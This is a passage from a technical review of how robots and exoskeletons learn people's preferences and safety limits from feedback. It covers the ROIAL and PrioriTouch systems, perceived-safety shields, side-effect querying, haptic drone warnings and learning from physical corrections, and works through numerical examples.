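Three non-disabled people tried ROIAL in Atalante, each walking with 40 gaits. The gaits varied in step length, step duration and how far the pelvis tilted sideways (roll) and forwards (pitch), which gave 1,750 combinations. The program learned from the first 30 gaits, less than 2% of the combinations. Li and colleagues used the last 10 to test its predictions, without telling the wearers that the test had begun. They left out of the test any gaits that the model predicted would be very bad.

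Most of the predicted labels were within one category of the label the wearer gave, but that is a lenient standard with only four categories. A program that always predicted "neutral" would meet it whenever the true label was bad, neutral or good. Li and colleagues report that the labels were very noisy, perhaps because of the order in which people tried the gaits or how much experience they had.

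The maps show that all three wearers strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvic roll and pitch, but disagreed about step length and duration. Pitch appeared to matter most to the one person who had never worn the exoskeleton, while duration and roll appeared to matter most to the two experienced wearers. If larger studies find the same difference, a clinic might have to repeat the procedure as a patient gets used to walking in the machine. But this study had only one novice, so the difference could just as easily be between individuals.

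### Hip exoskeletons in 2025 and 2026

Later work has moved towards lighter devices that help people who can already walk. A hip exoskeleton pushes the thigh forwards and back during each stride, and the wearer's comfort depends on how hard it pushes and when. These wearers supply most of the effort themselves, so researchers can learn from their energy use, which they could not do with Atalante.

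Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) tried to make the process as short as possible in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*. Eight healthy people, 27 years old on average, walked on a treadmill in a hip exoskeleton called eWalk and made 12 comparisons. For each one, they walked for 20 seconds with one pattern of assistance, 5 seconds with none and 20 seconds with another, so the comparisons took about nine minutes plus the time to answer. The program chose from 40 randomly generated patterns that differed in six features, such as the strength and timing of the push. The researchers limited the peak push to between 5 and 8 newton-metres to keep every pattern comfortable.

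Ramella and colleagues used a weighted sum of features as the reward instead of a Gaussian process. This simple model needs few answers, but it can only represent "more is better" or "less is better" for each feature. No set of weights can represent the preference of someone who likes a push at 15% of the stride but dislikes pushes at 10% and 20%.

The wearers ended up with clearly different patterns, and they tended to choose pushes in time with their own movement, so the motors wasted less power working against them. In a second round, people still preferred their own pattern to an altered version. But the alterations were large, changing the peak push by 2 newton-metres when the whole range was only 3, so this confirms each person's rough preference more than its details.

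Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, returned to the Gaussian process and also tuned six settings. These are the timing and strength of three points on a curve that describes the exoskeleton's push over one stride. In each of 20 rounds, the wearer tries two curves and picks one. If the wearer has no preference, the program records one vote for each curve.

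To choose the curves, the program ranks candidates by

mean + √β × standard deviation

This resembles the ROIAL rule, but the program picks the curve with the highest score instead of accepting everything above a threshold. A large β favours curves with uncertain estimates, and a small β favours curves with high means. Suppose one curve has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With β at 2.5, the scores are 0.66 and 0.77, so the program picks the second curve. With β at 0.25, they are 0.55 and 0.45, so it picks the first. Liu and colleagues use a larger β for one curve of each pair and a smaller β for the other, so that each round combines an exploratory choice with a safer one.

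They also speed up the search by drawing about 90% of the candidates from near curves with high estimated utility and the rest at random. In a comparison on the real device, the estimates settled within 20 rounds with this step but were still fluctuating without it. Physical safety does not depend on the wearer's answers, because the researchers set bounds on every setting before the trials begin and the program cuts off any value outside them.

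Five healthy people who had used the exoskeleton before went through the procedure at three walking speeds, in sessions that averaged about 21 minutes. At the end of each session, the wearers compared the program's final curve with random ones, but were not told that learning had finished. They chose the final curve 90.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The paper reports this figure as validation accuracy, but it doesn't measure how close the final curve was to the ideal one or how many of all the wearers' choices the program predicted. The wearers were more likely to pick a random curve when it resembled the final one. A tougher test would compare the learned curve with a good standard curve that suits most people, since a clinic without the program would use something like that.

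### From stored settings to a policy

Wearers walk at different speeds during the day, so Liu and colleagues turned the results into a policy for use outdoors. The exoskeleton measures the time each stride takes in seconds, T, and estimates the walking speed in metres per second as 7.2 × exp(−2T) + 0.2. For example, a stride of 1.1 seconds gives a speed of 1.0 metres per second. The device then uses the settings that the wearer's choices had produced for that speed.

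The wearer's feedback updates this policy 20 times at each speed, and then the learning stops. During the 800-metre outdoor walk, the exoskeleton switched between stored results, and a wearer who disliked the push on a slope could not change it. Someone whose strength returned after a stroke would need another session at every speed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the sessions still take a lot of the wearer's time and suggest looking for faster methods in future work.

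Baek, Park and Kim (2026) tried to reduce that burden in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* by reusing a wearer's earlier answers. Their Gaussian process models utility over settings and walking conditions together. The correlation between two utilities is the correlation for the settings multiplied by the correlation for the conditions, so an answer at 1.25 metres per second also shifts the estimates at 1.00 and 1.50, but by less.

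Nine healthy adults provided the data. Six wore an ankle exoskeleton and tried 101 patterns of assistance at each of three speeds. Six, including three from the ankle group, wore an elbow exoskeleton and lifted weights in five conditions that varied the load and how many unassisted curls they had done beforehand. For each person, Baek and colleagues first mapped the utilities in each condition from all the answers, then checked how closely a model could reproduce that map from a few answers. With five trials per condition, sharing answers across conditions raised the correlation with the full map from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. A model that learned each condition separately would have needed about eight trials for the ankle and six for the elbow to do as well.

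That saves roughly three trials per speed for the ankle and one per condition for the elbow. With 16 or more trials per condition, sharing slightly worsened the match with the elbow maps but still predicted new answers better. In simulations where the preferred settings changed abruptly between conditions, sharing was clearly harmful because the model carried over answers that no longer applied. Baek and colleagues also worked entirely from recorded answers, and nobody has yet shown that a wearer would reach a good setting sooner with this method running live.

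They also suspect from their data that some people who felt a strong push at the wrong moment became wary of strong pushes in general. If so, the order of trials can affect the preferences that a program measures as it keeps learning, and one badly chosen gait early on may influence many later answers. Earlier research by Ingraham and colleagues also found that preferred assistance can change with experience of the device.

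### Starting from other people's choices

The methods so far start with only the wearer's own answers, so the first few trials are close to random. According to Liu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues (2023), working with an ankle exoskeleton, instead collected comparisons from several people, trained a neural network to predict which of two settings a person would prefer, and then tuned four settings for each new wearer. Because such a program starts with a network trained on other people's preferences, it can avoid what most people would probably dislike, even in the first trial.

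This matters most for the people who can least tolerate bad trials. A stroke patient who tires after ten minutes of walking may never get past the random trials at the start of a program that learns from scratch. Their preferences are also the hardest to predict from other people's. If the training data come from healthy adults, the program may begin with settings that suit a symmetrical stride and push a weak leg too hard or too late. Liu and colleagues similarly object that preference networks generalise poorly from one person to another, and add that collecting large amounts of data from rehabilitation patients is often impractical.

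It is unclear from the published figures which approach is faster, because the devices and tasks differ, and probably also what counts as a round. Liu and colleagues list 50 rounds for Lee's four settings, 20 for their own six, and 12 for the two settings of a back-support suit that Arens and colleagues tuned in 2025 without pre-training. A fair test would run both approaches on the same exoskeleton with the same wearers, including some unlike the people who supplied the training data.

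A program can also combine the two approaches. It could start with estimates based on other people's answers and treat them as highly uncertain, so that a few answers from the wearer can overrule them. Baek and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which the trial histories of experienced wearers sped up the search for inexperienced ones. It would help safety to use other people's answers mainly to rule out settings at the start and leave the final choice to the wearer.

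### Comfort, preference and energy use

The researchers often describe their aim as comfort, but most of them asked about something else.

| Study | Wearers | What the wearers judged | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues (CoSpar) | 3 able-bodied | Whether this gait was better than the last | Preference; energy use, which was uninformative |
| Li and colleagues (ROIAL) | 3 non-disabled | The same, plus a label | Preference; one label mixes comfort with perceived safety |
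| Ramella and colleagues | 8 healthy | Which of two patterns they preferred | Preference; the motors' mechanical power, but not the wearer's energy use |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 healthy | Which of two patterns they preferred | Preference; energy use, heart rate and muscle activity afterwards |
| Baek and colleagues | 9 healthy | Whether the ankle push was acceptable or the elbow push helpful, plus comparisons | Preference |

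Lee and colleagues also optimised preference. None of the studies in the table used a separate scale for comfort, and none included anyone with a walking impairment. Baek's two labels show how much the wording can matter. A strong push at the elbow may help with a heavy weight but also pinch the arm, so rating it as helpful does not show whether it was comfortable.

Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that assistance cut the wearers' energy use by 14.5% to 15.4% compared with "unassisted walking", which meant wearing the 3.8-kilogram exoskeleton with its motors off. Compared with walking without the device, the reduction was 8.6% to 13.0% on the treadmill and 4.5% outdoors. The second comparison is the one that matters to somebody deciding whether to wear it. Only two or three people took part in these tests.

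A sensible standard pattern might have saved just as much energy, so the savings are not evidence that following people's preferences reduces energy use either. The closest evidence is that two people's peak muscle activity was about 19% to 23% higher with random patterns than with the ones they had helped to choose. People wearing a hip exoskeleton may often prefer patterns that save energy, since a push at the wrong moment is both tiring and unpleasant. But they may also accept extra effort for a steadier stride.

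## Learning limits on force, distance and action from complaints

If someone accepts a more tiring walk in exchange for a steadier stride, a robot that maximises their utility will keep making that trade for them. Few people would want a robot to trade their pain for some other benefit, but a robot that treats complaints only as lower scores can do so, like the one that scrubbed harder to get skin cleaner.

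Suppose a robot can wipe a patient's back with one of three forces. It loses one point for every minute the wash takes, and it has learned from the patient's complaints to subtract more points for soreness.

| Force | Minutes | Points lost for soreness | Total lost | Total if soreness counts double | Total if soreness and time both count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 N | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
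| 25 N | 7 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| 35 N | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

At first the robot chooses 35 newtons because that loses the fewest points. If an engineer notices the problem and doubles the penalty for soreness, the robot switches to 15 newtons. If the ward then gets busy and somebody doubles the penalty for each minute, the robot goes back to 35. A limit of 20 newtons would rule out the two painful options regardless of the time penalty.

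For any one task, an engineer can usually find a weight for soreness that makes the robot behave as it would under the limit. If the task changes, that weight may be too small, and nobody will find out until the robot hurts someone.

Constrained reinforcement learning lies between the two approaches. The robot maximises its reward while keeping a separate cost within a budget. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) describes a way to learn that cost from people who label situations as safe or unsafe between rounds of practice. It uses two labels because people are less consistent when they give numbers. However, the budget usually applies to the average total cost. If the budget is one unsafe moment per bath, a robot stays within it if it causes none in nine baths and ten in the tenth, whereas a force limit that applies at every instant would forbid all ten.

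A robot may be unable to satisfy all its limits at once. An arm reaching across a patient, for example, may have to rest on either the belly or the shoulder, and both may be sore. PrioriTouch, the bed-bathing system described at the start, tries to solve the problem of deciding which limit to prioritize.

### Where the force limits come from

Madan and colleagues give each part of the body a starting limit:

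limit = 0.7 × pain threshold × sensitivity ratio

The pain threshold comes from an earlier study of the forces people can bear, and the 0.7 is a safety margin. The sensitivity ratio comes from a survey about where people would accept a robot's touch. It is the number of times participants selected a body part, divided by the number of times they selected the most popular part.

Suppose that the arm and the abdomen both have a pain threshold of 100 newtons, and that participants selected the arm 80 times, more than any other part, and the abdomen 40 times. The arm then has a ratio of 1 and a limit of 70 newtons, while the abdomen has a ratio of 0.5 and a limit of 35 newtons.

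The survey had 98 participants between 32 and 77 years old, and half reported a disability. They saw a drawing of a soft, inflated, human-shaped helper robot and an outline of a body divided into 37 regions. They marked where they would be comfortable with the robot touching them for practical help, in an emergency, or to show sympathy. They selected the arms and hands most often, and rarely selected the buttocks or genitals.

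No robot touched these participants, so the ratio describes where people accept touch, not how much force they tolerate there. The buttocks carry much of a seated person's weight, but with a pain threshold of 200 newtons and a ratio of 0.05, their limit would be only 7 newtons. Such a low limit may respect people's privacy, but a robot that has to wash the area might not be able to clean it. Setting a limit too high is more dangerous. The body part where touch is most widely accepted gets a limit of 70% of its pain threshold, even if the patient has a swollen elbow. Many people who would welcome a robot's hand on their arm would object if it pressed with 70 newtons.

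The participants' answers also suggest that where people accept support can depend on how much force is involved, which a total count of selections would not show. Right-handed people favoured their dominant arm or hand for light support, but participants mostly chose the back for heavier support.

### From a complaint to a new order of priorities

After the complaint about the stomach, the system might lower the limit for the abdomen from 35 newtons to 30. Before the arm pulls back, the system also records the positions of the arm and the patient so the simulated copy can start from them.

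Lowering the limit may not be enough to relieve the patient, because the controller treats each limit as one of several ranked aims. It can use any of the arm's movements to meet the highest aim, but for each lower aim it can use only movements that do not disturb the aims above it. An arm with seven joints needs six degrees of freedom to hold a washcloth at a given position and angle, which leaves one for another movement, such as swinging the elbow. If the washing path ranks first and the abdomen limit second, the robot can swing its elbow to take weight off the abdomen, but then has no movement left to relieve the shoulder. If the abdomen limit ranks first, the robot protects the abdomen even if the cloth has to leave its path.

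A comfort limit in PrioriTouch is therefore less strict than the 20-newton limit in the earlier example. The robot can press on the abdomen with 40 newtons, even though the limit there is 30, if keeping to the path ranks higher and requires that force. But once the abdomen ranks above the path, the robot will not exceed the abdomen's limit to stay on the path, no matter how much cleaner the skin would get.

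The robot still has to find a good order, and seven body regions alone can be ordered in 5,040 ways. Madan and colleagues use a program that fills the order one place at a time. For each place, it predicts how well each remaining candidate would do, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the candidate with the highest total. The hip exoskeleton program used a similar bonus. The prediction takes into account the current forces and how far the cloth is from its path. It also takes into account which candidates already have a place, because each one near the top leaves less freedom for the rest.

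The program scores each order of aims by giving points for placing the body part the person complained about where it belongs and subtracting points for any force above a limit. It tries the orders in the simulated copy because moving one aim up the list can suddenly increase the force elsewhere on the body.

The pauses for simulation averaged 52 seconds and fell to about 30 as the system's estimates improved. Madan and colleagues consider this suitable for use during the task, but three complaints could add more than two minutes of waiting, which may be too long for a patient who is wet and undressed. They also tested a less accurate copy, in which the collision shapes matched the visible surfaces only 75% as closely, and the system needed modestly more feedback, about 12%. That test covered only errors in shape, and people's bellies also differ in how they give way under pressure.

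### Tests with people and with simulated users

The evidence that PrioriTouch keeps forces within people's limits comes from simulated users. In a simulated bath, Madan and colleagues tested three user models on four washing paths, with contact on seven body regions. PrioriTouch exceeded the limits significantly less often than a fixed order of priorities, and less often than a simple rule that moved the most exceeded limit to the top of the order. In another test, a real robot arm pushed through a maze of upright cylinders that stood for body parts, and the feedback was triggered when the arm exceeded a cylinder's force limit.

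The simulated user compares each force with its own limit, complains when the force is too high and always names the right body part. A real patient may complain late, point to the wrong place or stay quiet. These tests show that the method can learn from accurate complaints, but Madan and colleagues acknowledge that very ambiguous early feedback can slow it down.

They also tested the system with eight people who had no visible mobility limitations. The participants lay still, as if they had limited mobility, while the robot wiped ground coffee off an arm and a leg. Seven of the eight preferred PrioriTouch to the simple rule. If people had no preference between the two, at least seven of eight would choose PrioriTouch about 3.5% of the time, so the result is encouraging for such a small group.

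| Average rating, out of 5 | Simple rule | PrioriTouch |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| Perceived safety | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Comfort | 4.65 | 4.82 |

A one-point change in one or two ratings could produce the difference in perceived safety. Comfort ratings were close to the maximum with both methods, which left little room for improvement. The largest gain was in how well the robot cleaned, so participants may have preferred PrioriTouch mainly because it removed more of the coffee. One participant commented that both methods got stuck at first and that PrioriTouch did well on its second attempt.

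In the study where 10 of 11 people preferred describing a sensation to naming a force in newtons, participants also found describing less mentally demanding, less hurried and less irritating. It was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person secretly does part of the software's job, so it tested which kind of feedback people like to give. It did not test whether software can work out the right change in force from "slightly uncomfortable".

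### When the patient asks for more force

Two of PrioriTouch's four requests raise a limit. Patients need a way to raise limits because a very light wipe can tickle or leave soap behind, and because complaints are sometimes mistaken. If each complaint lowered a force limit by 10% and nothing could raise it, ten complaints would reduce it to 35% of its original value.

Raising a limit is riskier than lowering it, and Madan and colleagues do not state a maximum for repeated increases. Suppose the limit for the abdomen starts at 35 newtons and each request raises it by 20%. After six requests it reaches about 105 newtons, above the assumed pain threshold of 100. A patient with normal feeling would probably object before then, but one with reduced feeling might not. Their paper mentions a fixed safety limit on force, but it is part of the simulated user, where it helps determine which body part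 the user complains about when several forces are too high.

A fixed ceiling on force would prevent this. One possible value, based on the starting formula, is 70% of the pain threshold without the survey ratio. In the example, the patient could then move the limit for the abdomen anywhere up to 70 newtons. A clinician would have to set a much lower ceiling for a leg without sensation or skin that tears easily, because an average pain threshold does not describe how much force that person's body can withstand.

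### Distances set by perceived safety

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces any robot action that would break a rule. The rule can concern people's preferences as well as danger, as in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (2023). In *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Marta, Pek and colleagues built shields from judgements of perceived safety. They argue that methods for proving a robot safe usually restrict it too much, because the proofs assume the worst possible conditions. A robot in a corridor, for example, would have to assume that anybody might step into its path.

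Their method has two loops. In the inner loop, the robot learns by trial and error while the shield removes some of its actions. For a robot moving among people, the shield enforces a minimum distance from them. In the outer loop, people look at examples of what the robot has learned and rate how safe it seems. Their ratings change the minimum distance, and the robot trains again under the new limit.

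This arrangement keeps people's judgements separate from the robot's reward for reaching its destination. Marta (2025) argues more generally in *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback* that a single reward cannot capture most human goals.

Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, sets out the mathematics. The program converts each rating, from "very unsafe" to "very safe", into a value for the shield's setting. "Fine" leaves the setting where it is, and stronger ratings move it further. The program then fits a bell curve to these values, draws samples from it and combines them with its previous estimate:

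new setting = (m/s² + n·x/r²) / (1/s² + n/r²)

Here m is the old setting, s is the program's uncertainty about it, x is the average of n samples, and r is the spread of the samples. Suppose the robot keeps 1 metre from people, with an uncertainty of 0.3 metres. People rate this as unsafe, and four samples average 1.3 metres with a spread of 0.4 metres, so the new distance is 1.21 metres. If people then rate the new behaviour as very safe and four more samples average 0.9 metres, the distance falls to 1.08 metres.

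Ratings can therefore loosen the shield as easily as tighten it. Another weakness is that n in the formula counts samples rather than people, so a designer can raise the program's confidence by drawing more samples from the same curve, without asking anyone anything new.

Pek illustrates the method with a lunar-landing game and simulated people, who regarded using more than 85% of the main engine's power as unsafe. The program found the right cap on engine power even when half the feedback was random, although it then needed more rounds. This is good evidence that the method can cope with random mistakes. It would not correct a mistake that most people share, such as underestimating how long a heavy robot takes to stop, because averaging more answers does not remove a shared error.

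Marta and colleagues also ran two user studies with the mobile robot and report that people perceived its eventual behaviour as safe. That perception does not show whether the distances were also physically safe.

The formula itself sets no minimum distance. The robot in the earlier stopping-distance example needed 0.28 metres and 0.75 seconds to stop from 0.75 metres per second. In that time, somebody walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 1.2 metres. The robot therefore has to start braking about 1.5 metres away from the person to be standing still when they meet, so the 1.08 metres that people's ratings produced would be too short.

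This calculation makes the kind of pessimistic assumption that Marta and colleagues object to, but it doesn't require the robot to always stay 1.5 metres away. At 0.25 metres per second, the robot needs only 0.43 metres. A designer could let ratings set the distance and have the robot slow down whenever that distance is too short for its speed. Pereira, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, also treat proof of safety and the feeling of safety as separate requirements. They point out that stopping the robot whenever a person enters a fixed zone can waste a lot of its working time.

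### Forbidding or replacing an action

Some complaints concern an action the robot should not take at all. Pek describes a method by van Waveren and colleagues in which a robot that fails at a task lists the steps it took and asks a non-expert how to avoid the failure. The method then turns the answer into a shield and retrains the robot.

In one simulated example, a robot delivering coffee kept getting stuck on a carpet. A non-expert told it never to move onto carpets. The robot always completed the delivery with this rule and never did without it. Other answers replace an action instead of forbidding it. For example, if the robot needs chopped tomatoes and there are none, a person can tell it to chop some.

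A ban can only tighten the limits on what the robot does. If the person is wrong, the robot usually becomes less useful, as the coffee robot would if it were banned from carpet and then moved to a house with carpet in every room. Pek warns that incorrect feedback can produce solutions that do not generalise. A ban can still cause harm if it forbids the only action that would avoid something worse. For example, the robot might need to back onto a carpet to let a person pass.

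Suggesting a replacement is riskier because it introduces a new action. Someone who dislikes a robot holding their wrist might suggest that it hold their upper arm instead, without knowing about a recent fracture there. The robot would have to check the suggested action against its fixed limits, as it would its own actions.

### Penalties that the robot can still trade away

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a robot that learns which actions are unsafe by choosing both what to ask and how to ask it. The 2026 version of the paper adds tests with people and a real robot arm. The paper focuses on "negative side effects", which are unwanted effects of the robot's actions that its reward does not include. Its examples involve damage to objects, such as knocking over a vase on the way to a bin.

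Asking for detailed feedback about everything would tire people, so the robot uses several formats. It can ask for a yes or no about an action, ask which of two actions is safer, have the person correct its movement, or have them demonstrate a safe one. In some versions, the person also says whether a side effect is mild or severe. The robot groups similar situations and asks most about the groups where people's answers differed from its predictions. It chooses a format based on how much that format has helped so far, how likely the person is to answer and how much effort the answer takes.

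The 2026 version's measure of disagreement can miss wrong predictions. For each situation, the program counts how many of the possible actions fall into each category of severity, and compares the counts from the feedback with the counts it predicted. Suppose a person says that moving left would break a vase and that the other three directions are safe, but the robot predicted that only moving right would break it. Both counts are three safe actions and one severe, so the measured disagreement is zero, even though the robot is wrong about which move would break the vase. A designer who adapted the method for physical care would have to compare the feedback with the predictions action by action.

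The formats also lose different information. When a person disapproves of an action without saying how bad it is, the program records it as severe. When a person compares two unsafe actions, the program records the chosen one as acceptable because it cannot record that both were bad. For example, a patient who says pressing on the ribs is better than pressing on the stomach might mean that both hurt, but the robot would learn that pressing on the ribs is acceptable.

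After learning, the program gives each action a penalty of 0, 5 or 10 for no, mild or severe side effects, and adds this to the task's ordinary penalties. In the simulated vase task, each move has a penalty of 1. Breaking a vase on a hard floor counts as severe, so the robot will take up to nine extra moves to avoid it. If the detour takes eleven extra moves, breaking the vase gives a lower total penalty. This is the same problem as in the painful wash example, because the person's feedback sets a fixed penalty and a long enough detour exceeds it.

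Feedback can loosen the penalties as well as tighten them. The robot starts by assuming that every action is safe, and an approval can lower a penalty it has learned from similar situations. Anand and Saisubramanian also assume that people's answers are accurate. If somebody wrongly approves a dangerous action, the method has no fixed limit to prevent the robot from taking it. It is reasonable to start by assuming that everything is safe when a robot is learning which objects are fragile in a simulation, but a robot that touches people should start by assuming that strong forces are unsafe.

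In three simulated tasks, the method did as well as or better than alternatives such as always asking in the format that took the least effort. The 2026 version adds a study in which 30 people taught a robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box past fragile objects, and reports that choosing questions this way speeds up learning. The researchers had decided in advance which collisions were mild and which were severe, so the study is about how well people can pass on a set definition of harm. A patient's own complaints about pain can't be checked against a definition like that.

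### Teaching a robot how strongly to warn

People can also adjust how a robot intervenes while they are controlling it. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) studies a drone that a person steers with a hand-held stylus. When the drone gets too close to an obstacle for its speed, the stylus pushes against the operator's hand. Some operators may want an early, strong push near pedestrians and a weaker one near a wall.

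The software works out the push from a rule about how quickly the drone may approach an obstacle. For a drone flying straight at a wall, the rule requires

acceleration away from the wall ≥ k₂ × closing speed − k₁ × spare distance

The spare distance is the distance to the wall minus a fixed safety margin. Suppose the drone is approaching the wall at 2 metres per second with 2 metres to spare, k₁ is 1 and k₂ is 2. The rule requires the drone to slow down by at least 2 metres per second squared. If the operator's command would keep the speed constant, it falls short by 2 metres per second squared, and the stylus pushes in proportion to this shortfall. Raising k₂ to 3 doubles the push and makes it begin at 6 metres to spare instead of 4. Raising k₁ to 2 while k₂ stays at 2 removes the push at 2 metres to spare.

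Operators would find it hard to choose k₁ and k₂ directly, so Zhang and Tron let them demonstrate what they want. After a flight, the operator watches the video, feels the recorded pushes again and makes some of them stronger or weaker. A Gaussian process extends these changes smoothly to nearby moments. The program then looks for the values of k₁ and k₂ that best reproduce the pushes the operator asked for, with separate values for different kinds of obstacle if needed.

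In one recorded session with a simulated drone, this reduced the average squared error in the force by 23.1% compared with the original settings. The average error fell by 16.5%, from 0.82 to 0.69, so most of the mismatch remained. Zhang and Tron measured the improvement on the same recording the program had learned from, so the result doesn't show how well the settings would suit another flight.

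Zhang and Tron then tried the method with a real drone and three obstacles. The operator asked for a stronger push near one obstacle, a weaker push near another and none near the third, and the new settings produced this pattern. They treat this as a demonstration rather than a measurement because the operator could not repeat exactly the same flight by hand. They plan a user study.

An operator can therefore weaken a warning or turn it off. The safety margin stays the same, and k₁ and k₂ must be positive and below a maximum. These limits do not prevent a collision, because the rule controls only the push on the operator's hand. The operator still steers the drone and can fly it into the wall by ignoring the push.

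Applying the rule to the drone itself would provide a real bound only with suitable values of k₁ and k₂. Even if both values are positive, as required, the drone can obey the rule and still cross the margin when k₂² is less than 4k₁. With k₁ at 4 and k₂ at 2, an operator who started from the position in the example and pushed forward as hard as the rule allowed would take the drone 0.38 metres past the margin.

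The operator is also often not the person at risk. Someone flying a drone past pedestrians may find the pushes annoying and turn them down, and the pedestrians have no say. A drone that flies near people would need a separate safeguard that can override the operator's command, with settings that the operator's feedback cannot change.

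## Learning from pushes, corrections and takeovers

Zhang and Tron's stylus pushes on the person's hand, but a person can also push a robot arm. Most arms treat that push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the usual method for robots that touch people, the arm behaves as if springs held it to its planned path, so it gives way to a push and returns when the person lets go. This softens the contact, but a person who wants the arm further from their face has to keep holding it there.

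Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that people often push a robot arm deliberately, so their pushes carry information. If somebody moves the arm, its plan and the priorities behind it were probably wrong. The idea goes back to a 2017 paper by Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan, in which the robot gives way like a spring but also changes its priorities and replans the rest of the task.

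### From a push to a new weight

The robot describes each possible path by a few features, such as how close it comes to the person or how far it tilts a cup, and scales each one between 0 and 1. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get the cost of the path, and follows the cheapest path it can find. Designers choose the features, and people's pushes change the weights:

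new weight = old weight − step × (feature on the corrected path − feature on the planned path)

Losey and colleagues write the rule for rewards instead of costs, so their version has a plus sign. Suppose the planned path has a closeness of 0.8 and the push bends it into one with a closeness of 0.5. With a step of 0.5, the weight on closeness rises by −0.5 × (0.5 − 0.8) = 0.15. Passing near the person now adds more to a path's cost everywhere, so the robot also keeps further away later in the task, where nobody has pushed it.

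The learning rule needs a whole corrected path, but a push is only a force at one moment. The robot therefore creates that path by bending its planned one in the direction of the force, keeping both ends fixed. The bend is proportional to the force, so a frail patient who pushes half as hard as a stronger person gets half the bend and roughly half the change in the learned weight. The patient may have to push again to get the distance that the stronger person gets with one push.

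Behind the rule is a choice model like the one for comparisons, in which a corrected path is more probable if it has a low cost and less probable if the bend took a lot of effort. The robot looks for a weight w that separates the two paths as much as possible without straying far from the old weight. In the example, it maximises

0.3 × w − (w − old weight)² / (2 × 0.5)

and the maximum lies 0.15 above the old weight. The step, 0.5, determines how readily the robot gives up its earlier estimate. A large step suits a robot whose starting weights were a guess, but it also makes one misleading push more harmful.

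How much a push teaches also depends on how the designer measures closeness. *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023) measures closeness to an obstacle as e^(−βd²), where d is the distance and β sets how quickly the value falls. With the same curve for people, β at 1 and distances in metres, the push in the example moves the arm from 0.47 to 0.83 metres away. Pushing a robot from 2 to 2.5 metres away would lower its closeness only from 0.018 to 0.002, so the robot would learn almost nothing. This curve would suit an arm at a bedside, but not a mobile robot that somebody wants on the other side of the room.

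### Tests against a robot that springs back

Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) describes the 2017 study, in which 10 people used both the learning robot and a robot with only impedance control. The robot began each of three household tasks with the wrong priorities. It tilted a cup, carried an object too high above a table, or passed over a laptop, and participants had to push it to correct it. The learning robot performed the tasks significantly better, and people spent significantly less time and effort pushing it. They also felt that it understood their preferences better.

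The learning robot was compared with one that forgot every push, which is a weak baseline. Avaei and colleagues point out that in the key earlier studies, including this one, the experimenters told participants which preference to teach. The results are therefore good evidence that people can teach a robot a given objective by pushing it, but not that a robot can learn what people would want for themselves. All three tasks involved a cup, a table or a laptop, so participants were correcting task errors rather than movements that made them uncomfortable.

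In simulations, Losey and colleagues found a negligible difference between their fast rule and a fuller calculation that they ran offline. The rule also did better than bending the current path without learning any weights.

Avaei and colleagues let participants choose their own preferences. The learning rule was the same, but a person guided the arm through the whole movement after each attempt, and the robot compared this demonstration with its plan. It learned the path and the speed separately, so people could teach them one at a time. Non-experts taught it their preferences in a few rounds. However, guiding an arm through a whole movement takes much more strength and reach than pushing it, and many patients could not do it.

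### One push changes several features

It is hard to change only one aspect of a seven-jointed arm's motion by pushing it. Someone who pushes the arm away from their face may also tip the cup it is carrying and make its route longer. The step in the table is again 0.5.

| Feature | Planned path | Corrected path | Old weight | New weight if all features count | New weight if one feature counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
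| Closeness to the person | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Tilt of the cup | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Length of the route | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

If the robot treats each push as feedback on every feature, it lowers its estimate of how much the person minds a tilted cup. After a few such pushes, it might keep its distance but spill the tea.

Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that a person means to change one feature at a time. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, which here is closeness. The person can still change a different feature a moment later.

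This protects the cup, but it can slow learning. Consider a wider route that keeps the cup level, with features of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7. Before the push, it scores 1.05 and the planned path scores 1.00, where lower is better. If the push changes the weights on all features, the wider route then scores better, at 1.045 against 1.06, partly because the push also lowers the weight on length. If the push changes only the weight on closeness, the wider route scores 1.125 and the planned path 1.12, so the person has to push again.

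The remedy can also pick the wrong feature. Someone who wants the cup level may move the whole arm sideways while straightening the cup. If this changes closeness more than tilt, the robot learns about closeness and ignores the tilt.

People often need several pushes to show a robot what they want. They might first move the arm away and then straighten the cup. A robot that considers all features and treats each push separately would learn from the first push that tilting the cup is acceptable. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) proposes learning from the connected pushes together, so the robot could infer that the person wanted both distance and a level cup.

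### Pushes that the features cannot explain

A robot cannot learn what a person cares about if it has no feature for it. Avaei and colleagues note that the methods of Bajcsy and Losey cannot learn speed preferences in addition to path preferences. This is a serious gap for perceived safety, because people react to speed as well as distance. A patient who pushes the arm because it is moving too fast will teach it to keep further away, and it may then approach just as fast from another direction.

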